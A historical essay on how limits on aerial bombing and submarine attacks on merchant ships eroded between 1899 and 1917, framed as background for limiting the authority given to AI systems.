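# Limits on warfare and technology that collapsed under wartime and competitive pressure, and what they suggest about handing authority to AI

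## What restraint norms are and how they can fail

In the Second World War, the air forces of Britain, Germany and the United States bombed cities and burned large parts of them. The same three governments kept poison gas in store throughout the war but did not use it against each other's troops or towns, though Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its extermination camps. Governments had accepted or announced limits on both kinds of attack, but only the limit on using gas as a weapon held.

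States have often agreed not to use a weapon or method, then used it when a war or a rival meant that keeping the agreement would put them at a disadvantage. Companies have done the same with limits they set for themselves. This history is relevant to current proposals to limit artificial intelligence, including how far armies and firms may let AI systems make decisions that people make today. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to restrain weapons since antiquity to draw lessons for AI, and found mixed results. They report that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked well so far, while the limits on submarine warfare and on the bombing of cities did not last.

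A restraint norm is a shared expectation, written or not, that actors will refrain from something they are able to do and might gain from doing. A country that has no aircraft is therefore not observing a norm when it doesn't bomb anyone, and giving up a weapon that nobody wants takes little restraint. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bullet that leaves glass splinters in the body, where X-rays cannot find them. The glass makes the wound harder to treat but does no more to put the soldier out of the fight, so an army that renounces the bullet gives up almost nothing. A treaty protocol prohibits weapons of this kind, but compliance with it is weak evidence that a norm can hold anyone back. Scharre and Lamberth concede that most successful bans cover weapons that were not particularly effective, though they reject the stronger claim that states can never ban a useful one.

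The phrase "written or not" also matters, because two enemies can both hold back without a treaty, and a treaty can remain in force while nobody keeps it. A signed treaty is therefore weak evidence of what armies will do. *What Isn't a Norm* (2019) points out that scholars of international relations now rarely define the term "norm".

A norm collapses when the conduct it forbids becomes ordinary policy for the main actors. If a submarine captain sinks a merchant ship without warning and his government disowns him, he has violated a norm, but it has not collapsed. It collapses if his government and its enemies then order all their captains to do the same.

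Some scholars would object to the word "collapse". Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that a norm can survive even high levels of non-compliance, and that researchers who count violations mistake a change in behaviour for the end of the rule. One of their four examples is the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare, which is the sinking of merchant ships without warning. Others had pronounced that norm dead or dying, but Percy and Sandholtz hold that all four were being modified, being replaced or becoming obsolete. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that researchers have often reached competing conclusions because some look at a norm's legal form, some at compliance, and some at how far states agree in what they say about it. Here, "collapse" refers only to conduct.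 The expectation may survive a collapse and bind states again later, and Percy and Sandholtz are probably right that this happens more often than people think, but it does not protect the people harmed while the norm is being broken.

### Five ways a limit can end

Open violation is the ending that people remember. There are at least four others, and some of them break no rule at all.

1. One side violates the limit openly, others follow, and the conduct becomes routine. The bombing of cities in the Second World War went this way.
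2. The limit expires. In 1899 governments promised not to drop explosives from balloons, but they promised it for five years only.
3. A state withdraws lawfully, by giving the notice that the treaty requires, as several European states did from the ban on anti-personnel landmines in 2025 and 2026.
4. Officials reinterpret the limit, so that the words stay and the conduct changes. In the "war on terror" the United States narrowed the definition of torture, and the defenders of its interrogation methods never claimed that the ban on torture was illegitimate.
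5. A weaker rule takes the limit's place, as when an AI company that had promised to halt dangerous work issues a new policy under which it may carry on if its rivals do.

These endings differ in how easily an outsider can see them. A state withdraws by letter on a known date, and anyone can read an expiry clause in advance. Reinterpretation is much harder to notice because the government still affirms the rule, often sincerely. Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, describe norms that weaken because states challenge them "at the edges" rather than directly. The endings also differ in how much of the norm they leave behind. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, distinguish the abolition of a norm from its limitation. Expiry leaves nothing of the written promise, whereas a weakened rule still forbids something, and that remaining limit may be worth having.

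A limit can end in more than one way at once. For example, a government that has clearly broken a rule will often say it was following the correct interpretation of that rule, and it may come to believe this.

Percy and Sandholtz add obsolescence to the ways a norm can change. A rule becomes obsolete when the practice it governed disappears. This differs from failure because nobody has abandoned restraint.

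### Reciprocity, reprisal and the general participation clause

Much of the written law behind the older cases comes from two conferences at The Hague. Governments convened the first, held from 18 May to 29 July 1899, to discuss disarmament. They achieved almost nothing on that subject, but agreed on conventions on the conduct of war and declarations against particular weapons. At the second, in 1907, delegates of some forty governments revised the rules for armies in the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907). Its preamble expresses a wish to diminish the evils of war "as far as military requirements permit", which is a large exception. A state that broke the rules might have to pay compensation, but the convention created no court to try violations and no force to stop them during the war.

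That left the enemy to enforce the limits. Under reciprocity, each side keeps to a limit only as long as the other does. Scharre and Lamberth argue that this is what works in practice, and that in wartime militaries fear the enemy's reprisal far more than other countries' disapproval.

Under modern law, once a treaty applies, one side's crimes do not release the other from its duty to respect it. The ICRC, the Geneva-based Red Cross committee that promotes the laws of war, says reciprocity can help determine whether a treaty applies between two states, but not whether they must respect it. The Ukrainian Red Cross restates this rule in *The Principle of Non-Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from a country under invasion, where it is presumably hard to defend. The legal rule is compatible with the strategists' view, because a duty can be unconditional in law even if the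 people who must carry it out watch the enemy closely before they decide whether to comply.

A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a government justifies as a response to the enemy's earlier unlawful act. Its purpose, in the ICRC's definition, is to make the enemy stop. Abraham Lincoln ordered reprisals in July 1863, during the American Civil War, when Confederate forces were killing or enslaving captured black Union soldiers. The Union would execute a Confederate prisoner for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war, and would put a Confederate prisoner to hard labour for every Union soldier enslaved, until that soldier was freed.

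Customary law sets conditions on reprisals. A government must first confirm that the enemy broke the law and try other means, such as protests and warnings. The national leadership, not a commander in the field, must make the decision. The response must be in proportion to the wrong, and the government must announce it publicly, because a secret reprisal cannot persuade the enemy to change its conduct. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law classes an act that fails these tests as revenge.

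The conditions are sensible but very hard to apply in wartime. Suppose bombs meant for a railway yard kill two hundred people in the streets beside it. The attacker knows whether it was aiming at the yard, but the side that was bombed does not, and may well conclude that the killings were deliberate and answer in kind. The attacker, believing that it broke no law, then sees the retaliation as an unprovoked crime. The Crimes of War project describes the result as a spiral, in which each party treats the other's reprisal as a new violation that justifies another reprisal. Most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the original act.

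Courts sometimes decide who was right, but long afterwards. In 1928, ten years after the First World War ended, arbitrators ruled that German attacks on the frontier of Portuguese Angola in late 1914 had not been lawful reprisals for an earlier incident there. Germany had made no prior demand, and its six acts of reprisal were out of all proportion to the incident.

Treaties have since banned reprisals against most targets. Prisoners of war were protected by 1929. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 extended the protection to the wounded, the shipwrecked and civilians in enemy hands, and a 1977 protocol extended it to the civilian population generally. So no treaty ruled out reprisals against the people of an enemy's cities in either world war. Even the 1977 ban is incomplete. The United States objected in 1987 that it removed a deterrent that protects civilians on all sides. Britain accepted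 the ban in 1998 with a reservation. If an enemy deliberately attacks civilians and ignores a formal warning, Britain considers itself entitled to take measures the protocol would otherwise forbid, but only to make the enemy stop.

The remaining term is the general participation clause, a treaty provision that ends the obligation in a war as soon as a state outside the treaty joins one side. If two countries at war have both promised not to drop explosives from balloons, and a third country that never made the promise joins one of them, all three may then drop explosives from balloons. The original two may do so even against each other, and even if the newcomer has no balloons. The clause protected a state from having to fight under rules that one of its enemies did not share, but it also meant that a very small country could free much larger ones from the treaty by entering the war.

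Under Article 2 of the 1907 convention, the rules apply only if all the belligerents are parties. The balloon promise, formally the first Hague conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* of 1899, already had three exits on a single page when the delegates signed it: a five-year term, a general participation clause like Article 2, and a right to withdraw on a year's notice.

Defendants at Nuremberg invoked the clause after the Second World War, arguing that the 1907 convention had not applied because some of the countries in the war had never joined it. The tribunal answered that by 1939 all civilised nations recognised these rules as the custom of war, so the rules bound Germany regardless of Article 2. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 then abolished the clause, according to the ILA Reporter, an Australian publication on international law.

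### Choosing cases by how they ended

Aerial bombing, submarine attacks on merchant ships, landmines and the safety policies of AI companies make a natural set because somebody loosened or abandoned a limit in each case. But since the cases were chosen for that outcome, they cannot show what caused it.

A historian who studies only broken limits can't tell whether something they have in common helped break them. Suppose a historian collects ten broken limits and finds that in all ten the government feared its enemy was about to break the limit first. Suppose also that thirty other limits held. If governments had the same fear in all thirty, then limits broke in ten of the forty cases with the fear. That is the same rate as for limits in general, so the fear doesn't help explain which ones broke. If governments had the fear in only three of the thirty, then limits broke in ten of the thirteen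 cases with the fear and in none of the twenty-seven without it, and the historian has found something important.

A collection of failures can show how limits collapse, including the order of events and the excuses given. It can also show that a condition, such as a particular fear among governments, is not necessary for collapse, if a limit broke without it. But it cannot show how often limits break when a given condition is present.

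Limits that held are harder to find than limits that failed, partly because they leave no destruction behind as evidence. According to the publisher's account of Legro's book on restraint in the Second World War, survivors and scholars tend to remember that war as the most unrestrained in history, although the belligerents at first observed limits on submarines and bombing, and observed the limit on gas for much longer. Non-use is also harder to interpret than use. A weapon may stay in its depot because of a norm, because it would not have worked, or because the army was not ready to use it. Anyone who cites gas as a limit that held has to show that the governments concerned could have used it and had some reason to.

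Gas is still the best comparison available for city bombing and submarine warfare, because all three involved the same war and largely the same governments. Many possible explanations, such as the character of the regimes or the bitterness of the fighting, therefore apply to all three and cannot account for why only the limit on gas held. In *Which norms matter*, Legro (1997) asks whether norms are central to world politics, as some scholars argue, or inconsequential, as others do. Three limits with different fates in one war offer a fair test of that question, though only three cases. Gas also differs from bombs and torpedoes in several ways at once, and a single limit that held cannot show which of those differences was decisive.

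## The Hague ban on dropping explosives from the air, 1899–1914

*Declaration (IV,1)*, agreed at The Hague in 1899, banned governments for five years from launching explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". Nobody had yet flown an aeroplane, but that phrase was broad enough to cover one. Armies could still own balloons and use them to observe the enemy. The ban applied only in wars between states that had accepted it, so it did not prohibit a government from bombing rebels in a colony or attacking a country outside the agreement.

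### Why the delegates made it temporary

Russia proposed the ban, and the delegates who spoke for it gave humanitarian reasons. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands expected chemists to produce poisonous or sleep-inducing gases that balloonists could drop on troops. He thought such an attack resembled treachery because soldiers could not guard against it. General Mounier of France feared that the bombs would hit non-combatants. The subcommission handling the question voted almost unanimously to make the ban permanent.

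A week later Captain William Crozier, an American delegate who had voted with the majority, asked his colleagues to limit the ban to five years. He said the balloons of 1899 carried little and could not be steered, so they dropped their explosives wherever they happened to pass, "like useless hailstones", on soldiers and civilians alike. He was content to forbid that. But he argued that a steerable aircraft might one day decide a battle by striking at its critical point, which would spare everyone elsewhere and might shorten the war. Because the delegates had no experience of such a weapon, he thought they should not ban it permanently. If balloons developed and their bad qualities still outweighed the good ones, governments could extend the ban later.

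France and Britain supported Crozier. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia tried to get ten years but failed, and the full commission then unanimously accepted five. Higgins's 1909 legal commentary, *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, credits Crozier with a "strenuous attempt" to make the ban permanent, when in fact he opposed making it permanent.

Crozier's case was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1899. It also suited the United States government, which disliked limits on weapons in general. Early in the conference, he had said that his country did not think restrictions on military inventions helped peace. Most of the other large powers behaved as if they agreed. Delegates rejected a ban on new high explosives by twelve votes to nine. Nobody voted for a freeze on the quality of field guns, and even Russia, which had proposed it, abstained. Russia was the only great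 power to vote for renouncing automatic rifles. Armies already had these weapons or expected to have them soon, but this was not true of bombs dropped from drifting balloons, and the ban on those passed without opposition.

### The renewal that most great powers refused

The ban's five-year term began with the first ratifications, on 4 September 1900. Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, the Dutch government's list of the parties, gives 4 September 1905 as the end date for all of them. China had ratified only in November 1904, so it was bound for less than ten months. No new agreement was ready when the ban lapsed, and the next conference did not open until June 1907.

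By then aircraft had improved. During the conference, the delegates heard that a German airship had flown at thirty miles an hour. They also heard that the French prime minister and war minister had spent two hours over Paris in the airship *La Patrie* and planned to station military airships at the forts on the German frontier.

Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years. According to Higgins, its delegate argued that renewal would refute the claim that states had accepted the ban in 1899 only because balloons were useless. Lord Reay, for Britain, asked whether land and sea were not enough places to fight. Louis Renault of France replied that the law already forbade bombarding churches and hospitals by any means, but allowed an army to destroy an arsenal or a barracks. He saw no reason why it should matter whether the explosive came from a cannon or a balloon. He added that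 aerial navigation was advancing quickly and that he was not prepared to give up the benefit of new discoveries.

The conference adopted the renewal by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. At Britain's suggestion, the ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference instead of for five years. France, Germany and Russia voted against. Germany had voted for it in committee on condition that everyone else did too, and French opposition probably decided Germany's final vote. Japan abstained because the great military powers were divided, and it saw little use in binding itself towards some of them when it would have to go on developing aircraft against the others. Italy must have voted in favour, since the count covers all 44 delegations and Italy was not among the opponents or abstainers, but it did not sign.

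Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the new declaration. FCDO's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), the text that the British government laid before Parliament, records that both ratified it on 27 November 1909. The third peace conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907).

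Royse (1928) argued in *Aerial Bombardment* that no state in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and that conferences succeeded only in banning weapons that did not work. He used the balloon ban as an example. The two votes on the ban fit his argument well. They took place eight years apart on nearly the same text, and the most obvious change between them was in the aircraft. France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan all ratified the first ban, but none of them signed the second.

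Britain fits this pattern less well, because it moved the other way. It did not sign in 1899, when balloons were useless, but ratified in 1909, when airships were flying. A likely reason is that an island behind a strong navy had more to lose from aircraft than France or Germany did, however well aircraft worked. Royse himself wrote that London had been safe from bombardment simply because no cannon could reach it from the Continent. So governments seem to have cared more about the advantage they expected over their rivals than about whether the weapon was useful in general. The positions of Germany and Japan also suggest that some governments might have accepted a ban that covered everyone, although Germany gave up very little by agreeing conditionally once France had refused.

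### Which states had an obligation in August 1914

Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) lists signatures and ratifications for the second ban. Together with the list for the first ban, it shows which states had signed or ratified each one by the outbreak of the First World War.

| State | 1899 ban (ended September 1905) | 1907 ban | Obligation in August 1914 |
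|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Did not sign | Ratified 1909 | Yes, towards other parties |
| United States | Signed only | Ratified 1909 | Yes, towards other parties |
| Belgium | Ratified 1900 | Ratified 1910 | Yes, towards other parties |
| Germany | Ratified 1900 | Did not sign | None |
| France | Ratified 1900 | Did not sign | None |
| Russia | Ratified 1900 | Did not sign | None |
| Italy | Ratified 1900 | Did not sign | None |
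| Japan | Ratified 1900 | Did not sign | None |
| Austria-Hungary | Ratified 1900 | Signed only | None |
| Ottoman Empire | Signed only | Signed only | None |

The Hague ban on dropping explosives from the air never applied between two enemies in the First World War, because every state that had ratified the 1907 version before the war either stayed neutral or fought on the Allied side. Germany's 1899 commitment had expired almost nine years before the war, and Germany had voted against the 1907 ban and never signed it. Britain had ratified it, but the ban bound Britain only toward other parties, so Britain too was free to bomb Germany. Scharre and Lamberth are therefore wrong about this ban when they write that Germany launched air attacks in the war "despite the 1899 and 1907 Hague prohibitions".

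Japan may have broken the 1899 ban, but Italy did not. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that both countries broke it by using balloons for bombing, Japan against Russia in 1904–1905 and Italy in Libya in 1911–1912. The ban had lapsed six years before Italy's campaign, and Italy's opponent, the Ottoman Empire, had never ratified it. Japan and Russia had both ratified the ban, which ran until September 1905, so if Japanese balloonists did drop explosives in Manchuria, Japan broke it while it was in force, which Germany never did.

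Without Crozier's five-year limit, France and Germany would at least have had to withdraw openly, with a year's notice, to be free of the ban. But Britain had never signed the 1899 text, so unless it had joined later, its entry into the war would have released everyone from even a permanent ban under the general participation clause.

### What counted as an undefended place

A separate rule from 1907 had no expiry date. At the second conference, Russia suggested replacing the temporary ban on all bombing from balloons with a permanent one covering only undefended towns, villages, houses and buildings. Italy proposed something similar. The rules for land warfare already forbade the bombardment of undefended places, so the delegates adopted a French proposal to add the words "by whatever means" to that rule, Article 25. Germany, France and Russia all refused the balloon ban but accepted the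 convention that contained this article. A charge against Germany is therefore stronger under Article 25 than under the balloon ban, although it depends on what "undefended" meant.

The delegates did not define it. Higgins noted at the time that the seventeen states that had not signed the balloon ban kept the right to bomb from the air any place outside "that undefined description".

On land, "undefended" had a fairly clear meaning. An army has no need to shell a town it can walk into, so a town that offers no resistance is undefended. An airship crew cannot occupy a town, and it may be flying over a city too far behind the front for its army to reach. It has to decide whether a garrison, a fort on the outskirts or a few anti-aircraft guns make the city defended. If the guns count, a city loses its legal protection by trying to protect its people against airships. Renault's argument raised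 a further difficulty. If an arsenal was a lawful target wherever it stood, a crew could aim at one in the middle of a town, and in 1914 crews could not aim well enough to spare the streets around it. Germany was still relying on the word "undefended" when it bombed Warsaw in 1939.

### Libya, Liège and Britain, 1911–1918

In 1911, during Italy's war against the Ottoman Empire, an Italian airman dropped bombs on targets near Tripoli. In August 1914, a German airship attacked the Belgian city of Liège. Its bombs missed their target and, by Scharre and Lamberth's account, killed nine civilians. Article 25 offered the city little protection, because Liège was fortified and the German army was attacking its forts. Airships also raided Antwerp and Paris in the first months of the war, and both sides were soon bombing each other's cities.

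Scharre and Lamberth say that Germany "showed no hesitation" in any of this, which is not quite right in the case of Britain. *London, Bombing of* (Castle, 2016), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, describes a disagreement within the German leadership. Rear Admiral Paul Behncke wanted to bomb London's docks and the Admiralty building, and hoped that civilian panic might make it doubtful whether Britain could continue the war. Kaiser Wilhelm II was markedly reluctant to approve raids, above all on London, and at first gave only conditional permission for airships. Germany thus held back for a while, even though the balloon ban did not oblige it to.

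Germany did not hold back for long. One of its seaplanes dropped the first bomb on British soil, at Dover, on 24 December 1914. Its airships reached Great Yarmouth and King's Lynn on 19 January 1915, and London on 31 May. Klein, writing for History.com, quotes Peter Strasser, the commander of the German airship corps, who defended the raids by saying that "modern warfare is total warfare" and that non-combatants no longer existed. On that view, it hardly matters whether a town is defended.

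Scharre and Lamberth count 51 German airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, which together killed about 1,400 people. Castle gives almost 5,000 casualties for the whole campaign, which ended in August 1918. The figures are compatible if his includes the injured, as "casualties" usually does. London Museum's *The First World War air raids on London* puts the dead in the capital at 668, nearly half the total. The raids achieved little militarily, and they killed very few people compared with the roughly 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died in the war.

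Crozier had said in 1899 that governments should extend the ban if more developed aircraft still did more harm than good. The raids on Britain would have been strong evidence for an extension, since the crews could not aim accurately and mainly caused fear. But the governments that refused to renew the ban made that decision in 1907, when they were guessing at what airships would be able to do, and they were already at war by the time the raids provided evidence.

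## Submarines and merchant ships in the First World War

The rules protecting merchant ships were long-standing custom, so unlike the balloon ban, they had no expiry date or general participation clause and applied to every navy in the First World War. German submarines largely followed them in 1914 and began to ignore them in 1915. Under pressure from the United States, Germany restored the rules, first for passenger liners and then, in May 1916, for all merchant ships. It abandoned them in February 1917, after its admirals calculated that doing so would win the war by August.

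### What the prize rules required

The prize rules let a navy take an enemy's trade without killing the people who carried it. Robertson, in *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, explains that traditional law treated merchant ships as civilian objects and their crews as civilians, whereas a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning. The American government wrote out part of the procedure for Germany in April 1916, in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)*. A captain who followed the rules went through these steps:

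1. He showed his flag and signalled the merchant ship to stop. He could attack at this point only if the ship resisted or kept fleeing.
2. He sent men across to examine its papers and cargo. This "visit and search" established who owned the ship and whether it carried contraband, meaning goods for the enemy's war effort.
3. If the ship was liable to capture, he put some of his own sailors aboard to take it into port as a prize. A court there decided whether the capture was lawful.
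4. If he could not bring the prize in, he could sink it in special circumstances, but only after moving the passengers, crew and ship's papers to a place of safety.

A submarine could hardly do any of this safely. Its main protection was staying hidden, but it had to surface to signal a ship, and there it was fragile enough for a merchant ship to ram it or sink it with a gun. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the average submarine lacked the speed and guns to be much of a threat to many merchant ships. A submarine also had no sailors to spare for a captured ship and no room for that ship's crew. Its captain could leave them in their lifeboats, but a small boat on the open sea is not a place of safety.

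Germany's revised prize regulations of 1916 made searches less dangerous for U-boats by letting them fire live shells across a ship's bows straight away and order the ship to send its papers over by boat. The changes did nothing to protect the ship's crew afterwards.

The rules also depended on what merchant captains expected. A captain who believed that the attacker would look after his crew had good reason to stop, as the law required, but one who expected to be torpedoed and left in an open boat had good reason to flee or ram the submarine. Each sinking without warning therefore made other merchant ships more likely to fight back, which gave U-boat captains more reason to fire without warning.

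Few people foresaw this. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 voted down a Russian proposal to ban submarines, which many then thought useful only for defending coasts. According to the Naval Submarine League, most naval leaders expected attacks on trade to follow the traditional rules. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, said in 1913 that he did not believe a civilised power would ever use submarines to sink merchant ships.

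### Armed merchantmen, decoy ships and the German war zone

In the first months of the war, U-boats mainly attacked warships. Scharre and Lamberth report that when U-boats stopped a merchant ship, they fired a warning shot, searched the ship and saw to the crew's safety before sinking it. Britain, whose own navy took captured ships to a prize court, still objected that Germany had made sinking them a general practice, when the law allowed it at most as an exception.

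In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, which in effect began a blockade of Germany. It had also been arming merchant ships since 1913. Churchill told Parliament that the guns were only for self-defence against armed enemy merchantmen, and the British ambassador assured the United States that the ships would never fire first. But under their instructions, captains could open fire on a submarine that was obviously pursuing them, even if it had not yet done anything hostile, and could treat any submarine that approached as an enemy. Britain also told them to ram surfaced submarines.

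Some British ships flew neutral flags. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers by topics, incoming papers chronologically under date of receipt* includes a complaint that the liner *Lusitania* used the American flag in early February 1915. It also includes the British Foreign Office's answer that using neutral flags was an established ruse of war.

Britain also sent out decoy ships, warships with hidden guns that were disguised as merchantmen. Their crews waited for a U-boat to surface and come close. In August 1915 one of them, the *Baralong*, flew the American flag as it approached a U-boat, which it then sank. The U.S. State Department also took up this use of the flag in its correspondence. Decoys worked best against a U-boat that surfaced to stop a ship, so they were most dangerous to captains who obeyed the prize rules. But the *Baralong* attack came too late to explain what Germany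 did in February 1915.

On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone (*German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain, 4 February 1915*). From 18 February its U-boats would sink enemy merchant ships there without warning, and neutral ships would enter at their own risk. Germany called this retaliation for Britain's interference with trade. According to van Pelt, Germany also argued, in a note from its ambassador in Washington, Johann von Bernstorff, that it could not possibly stop and search ships that carried weapons to sink its submarines. The United States had already protested on 10 February that, without a blockade, a navy's only right over neutral ships was to visit and search them (*Strict Accountability*, 1915, reprinted by Teaching American History).

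### The American proposal and the *Lusitania*

On 20 February the United States sent Britain and Germany identical notes proposing a bargain. Neither would use submarines against merchant ships except for visit and search, neither would let its ships fly neutral flags, and both would limit their use of mines. Britain would let food through to German civilians, and Americans would supervise its distribution.

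The idea had some chance of being accepted in London. Walter Hines Page, the American ambassador there, had recently lunched with the prime minister and the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. He reported in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State* that Britain might keep food off its list of absolute contraband, the goods a navy could always seize, if Germany stopped laying mines and stopped attacking merchant ships with submarines.

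Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany agreed to the American proposal and Britain refused, but Germany's agreement was conditional. Germany would restrict its submarines if British merchant ships stopped carrying guns and flying neutral flags, and if Germany could import animal fodder and industrial raw materials as well as food. The Spectator (1915) took these terms as a demand that Britain surrender the advantages of its naval supremacy.

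In his reply of 13 March, which Page forwarded to Washington, Grey said that Germany had broken the rules since the start of the war and showed no sign of stopping. Britain and France had by then announced that they would stop all trade with Germany. Grey admitted that this had the same aim as the German war zone, but said Britain would achieve it without sinking neutral ships or killing non-combatants. Each government thus presented its own measure as a reprisal for the other's.

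Britain also had little to gain from the bargain. Herwig calculates in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that Germany had an average of 48 U-boats available in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean combined for much of 1915. Britain would have had to loosen its blockade of an entire country to remove that threat.

On 7 May 1915 the submarine *U-20* torpedoed the *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. In *The First Lusitania Note to Germany* (1915), the American government argued that submarines could not in practice attack trade without breaking the rules, because they could neither capture ships as prizes nor sink them without leaving the people on board in small boats. Britain had made a similar argument when it rejected the February proposal, and Germany had said it could not search armed ships. All three governments therefore accepted that submarines had difficulty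 following the prize rules, but the United States concluded that submarines should leave merchant ships alone, while Germany concluded that the rules should give way.

### Restraint under American pressure

In August 1915 a U-boat sank the British liner *Arabic*, killing forty people, according to 1914-1918-Online. After an American protest, Germany ordered its captains not to sink passenger ships without warning and to provide for the safety of those on board. On 1 September it promised the United States that it would not sink liners without warning. This promise, known as the Arabic pledge, did not protect cargo ships. In October Germany offered to disavow the attack and pay compensation.

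Captains did not always obey the order. On 4 September a U-boat torpedoed another liner, the *Hesperian*. But attacks on merchant ships generally fell for the rest of the year. American pressure also worked on Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, which admitted liability for an attack on the liner *Ancona* within a month of the United States demanding that it disavow the attack.

The United States put pressure on both sides. In January 1916 it wrote to all the governments at war that the only reason now to arm merchant ships was to overpower submarines and prevent them from carrying out visit and search. It asked for limits on both the guns and the submarines, but got neither.

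On 24 March 1916 an explosion wrecked the French steamer *Sussex* in the English Channel. In a note that appears in The Commoner's *The Submarine Issue* (1916), President Woodrow Wilson treated the explosion as one of a series of German submarine attacks and threatened to break off relations unless Germany changed its methods. Germany gave way on 4 May with a promise that became known as the Sussex pledge. According to the summary in the U.S. State Department's *German reply of May 4, 1916*, U-boats would observe visit and search and provide for the safety of everyone on board before destroying a ship, unless it tried to escape or resisted. De Santiago Ramos (2015) stresses in *Sussex Pledge* that the promise protected merchant crews, whom the Arabic pledge had not covered, even when their ships carried war material.

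Germany in effect treated the pledge as conditional on Wilson putting similar pressure on Britain over the blockade, but the United States had accepted it on 8 May as unconditional. By June, officials in Berlin were complaining that Wilson had not pressed Britain. James Gerard, the American ambassador in Berlin, expected Germany to resume unrestricted submarine warfare in the autumn, or by about February or March 1917 at the latest.

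Some of the best evidence that U-boats held back under the Sussex pledge comes from an opponent of the pledge, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the German Admiralty Staff. In December 1916 he complained that Germany was waging only a "limited" submarine war on trade. By his figures, this war had sunk an average of 400,000 tons of shipping a month over the previous two months and an unrestricted one would sink 600,000, so restraint was preventing about a third of the possible sinkings.

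### The Holtzendorff memorandum

In a memorandum of 22 December to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who led the army, Holtzendorff (1916) argued that Germany had to win before August 1917, because otherwise all the countries at war would be exhausted and the outcome would be fatal for Germany. Britain was keeping its allies in the war and depended on imports.

He estimated that ships totalling about 10.75 million tons were supplying Britain, including 3 million tons of neutral shipping. He then compared how much of this tonnage Germany could remove in five months with and without the limits. The neutral figure below reflects his estimate that at least two-fifths of neutral ships would be too frightened to sail.

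| Effect over five months | Unrestricted campaign | Limited campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 3.0 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
| Neutral ships frightened away | 1.2 million tons | None counted |
| Share of Britain's supply shipping lost | 39% | About 18% |

The unrestricted campaign would thus remove an extra 2.2 million tons of shipping, more than half of it by frightening ships away rather than sinking them. Holtzendorff therefore insisted that the campaign begin the moment Germany announced it, leaving neutrals no time to prepare. Sinking ships without warning was safer for U-boats, but the plan also needed the terror it caused, which the prize rules existed to prevent.

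Poor harvests strengthened his case, because North America had little wheat to spare and Britain would have to fetch it from Australia and India, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. He also expected shortages of fats, metals and the timber that supported coal mines, and thought the British lacked the discipline for rationing. He predicted that if the campaign began by 1 February 1917, Britain would ask for peace within five months, before 1 August.

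Holtzendorff considered war with the United States so serious that Germany should take every step to avoid it, but he would not give up a weapon he expected to bring victory. He told Hindenburg to assume that the United States would enter the war. He argued that American troops would lack ships to carry them, that American money could not replace lost ships, and that the United States would not fight on alone once Britain had sued for peace.

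Holtzendorff's opponents had warned of this outcome. The Spectator (1917) reported a secret memorandum of February 1916 in which Karl Helfferich, the treasury secretary, answered the navy's promise of victory within six months. He wrote that the navy had not proved its forecast and that the submarine campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. Herwig shows, however, that most of the later argument was about Holtzendorff's figures, which he had recruited bankers, grain merchants and professors to produce. Critics spent their effort disputing statistics about tonnage and wheat, and by then the main question was whether the campaign would work.

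On 9 January 1917 the Kaiser, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg and the military leaders met at army headquarters in Pless and approved unrestricted submarine warfare. The day before, Hindenburg had said that Germany expected war with America and that its situation could not get any worse. Bethmann Hollweg saw the U-boats as Germany's "last card" but thought their chances were good. Germany announced the campaign on 31 January, a day before it began. The United States broke off relations on 3 February and declared war on 6 April.

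### The forecast and the result

The U-boats sank about as much as Holtzendorff had promised. Herwig gives an average of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 for the next two, against forecasts of 600,000 and then 500,000. In April Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, the head of the British navy, told the American admiral William Sims that Germany would win unless Britain could stop the losses, and that he saw no way to do it. Yet Britain had not asked for peace by 1 August.

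Holtzendorff's mistake was to assume that losing ships would force Britain to surrender. Britain needed about 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry, and the government could give grain priority over other cargo. It introduced mild rationing, mixed other flours into bread and made farmers plough up grassland. Holtzendorff also relied on fear to keep neutral ships away, but that fear did not last. Soon after the campaign began, Germany had to make agreements with Denmark, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries that let them keep trading with Britain.

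Holtzendorff had dismissed convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing under escort, as easy targets, but only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost, or about one in 240. Convoys were not fully under way until the summer of 1917, so they better explain why Germany could not win later than how Britain survived until August.

Holtzendorff was right that American troops would arrive slowly. Only 225,000 had landed in France by the end of 1917, but half a million were at the front by the summer of 1918. Nearly half of the soldiers whom the U.S. Navy escorted across the Atlantic travelled in German liners that the United States had seized in its ports. Holtzendorff had told Hindenburg that the Germans could damage most of those ships so badly that they would be unusable in the first months.

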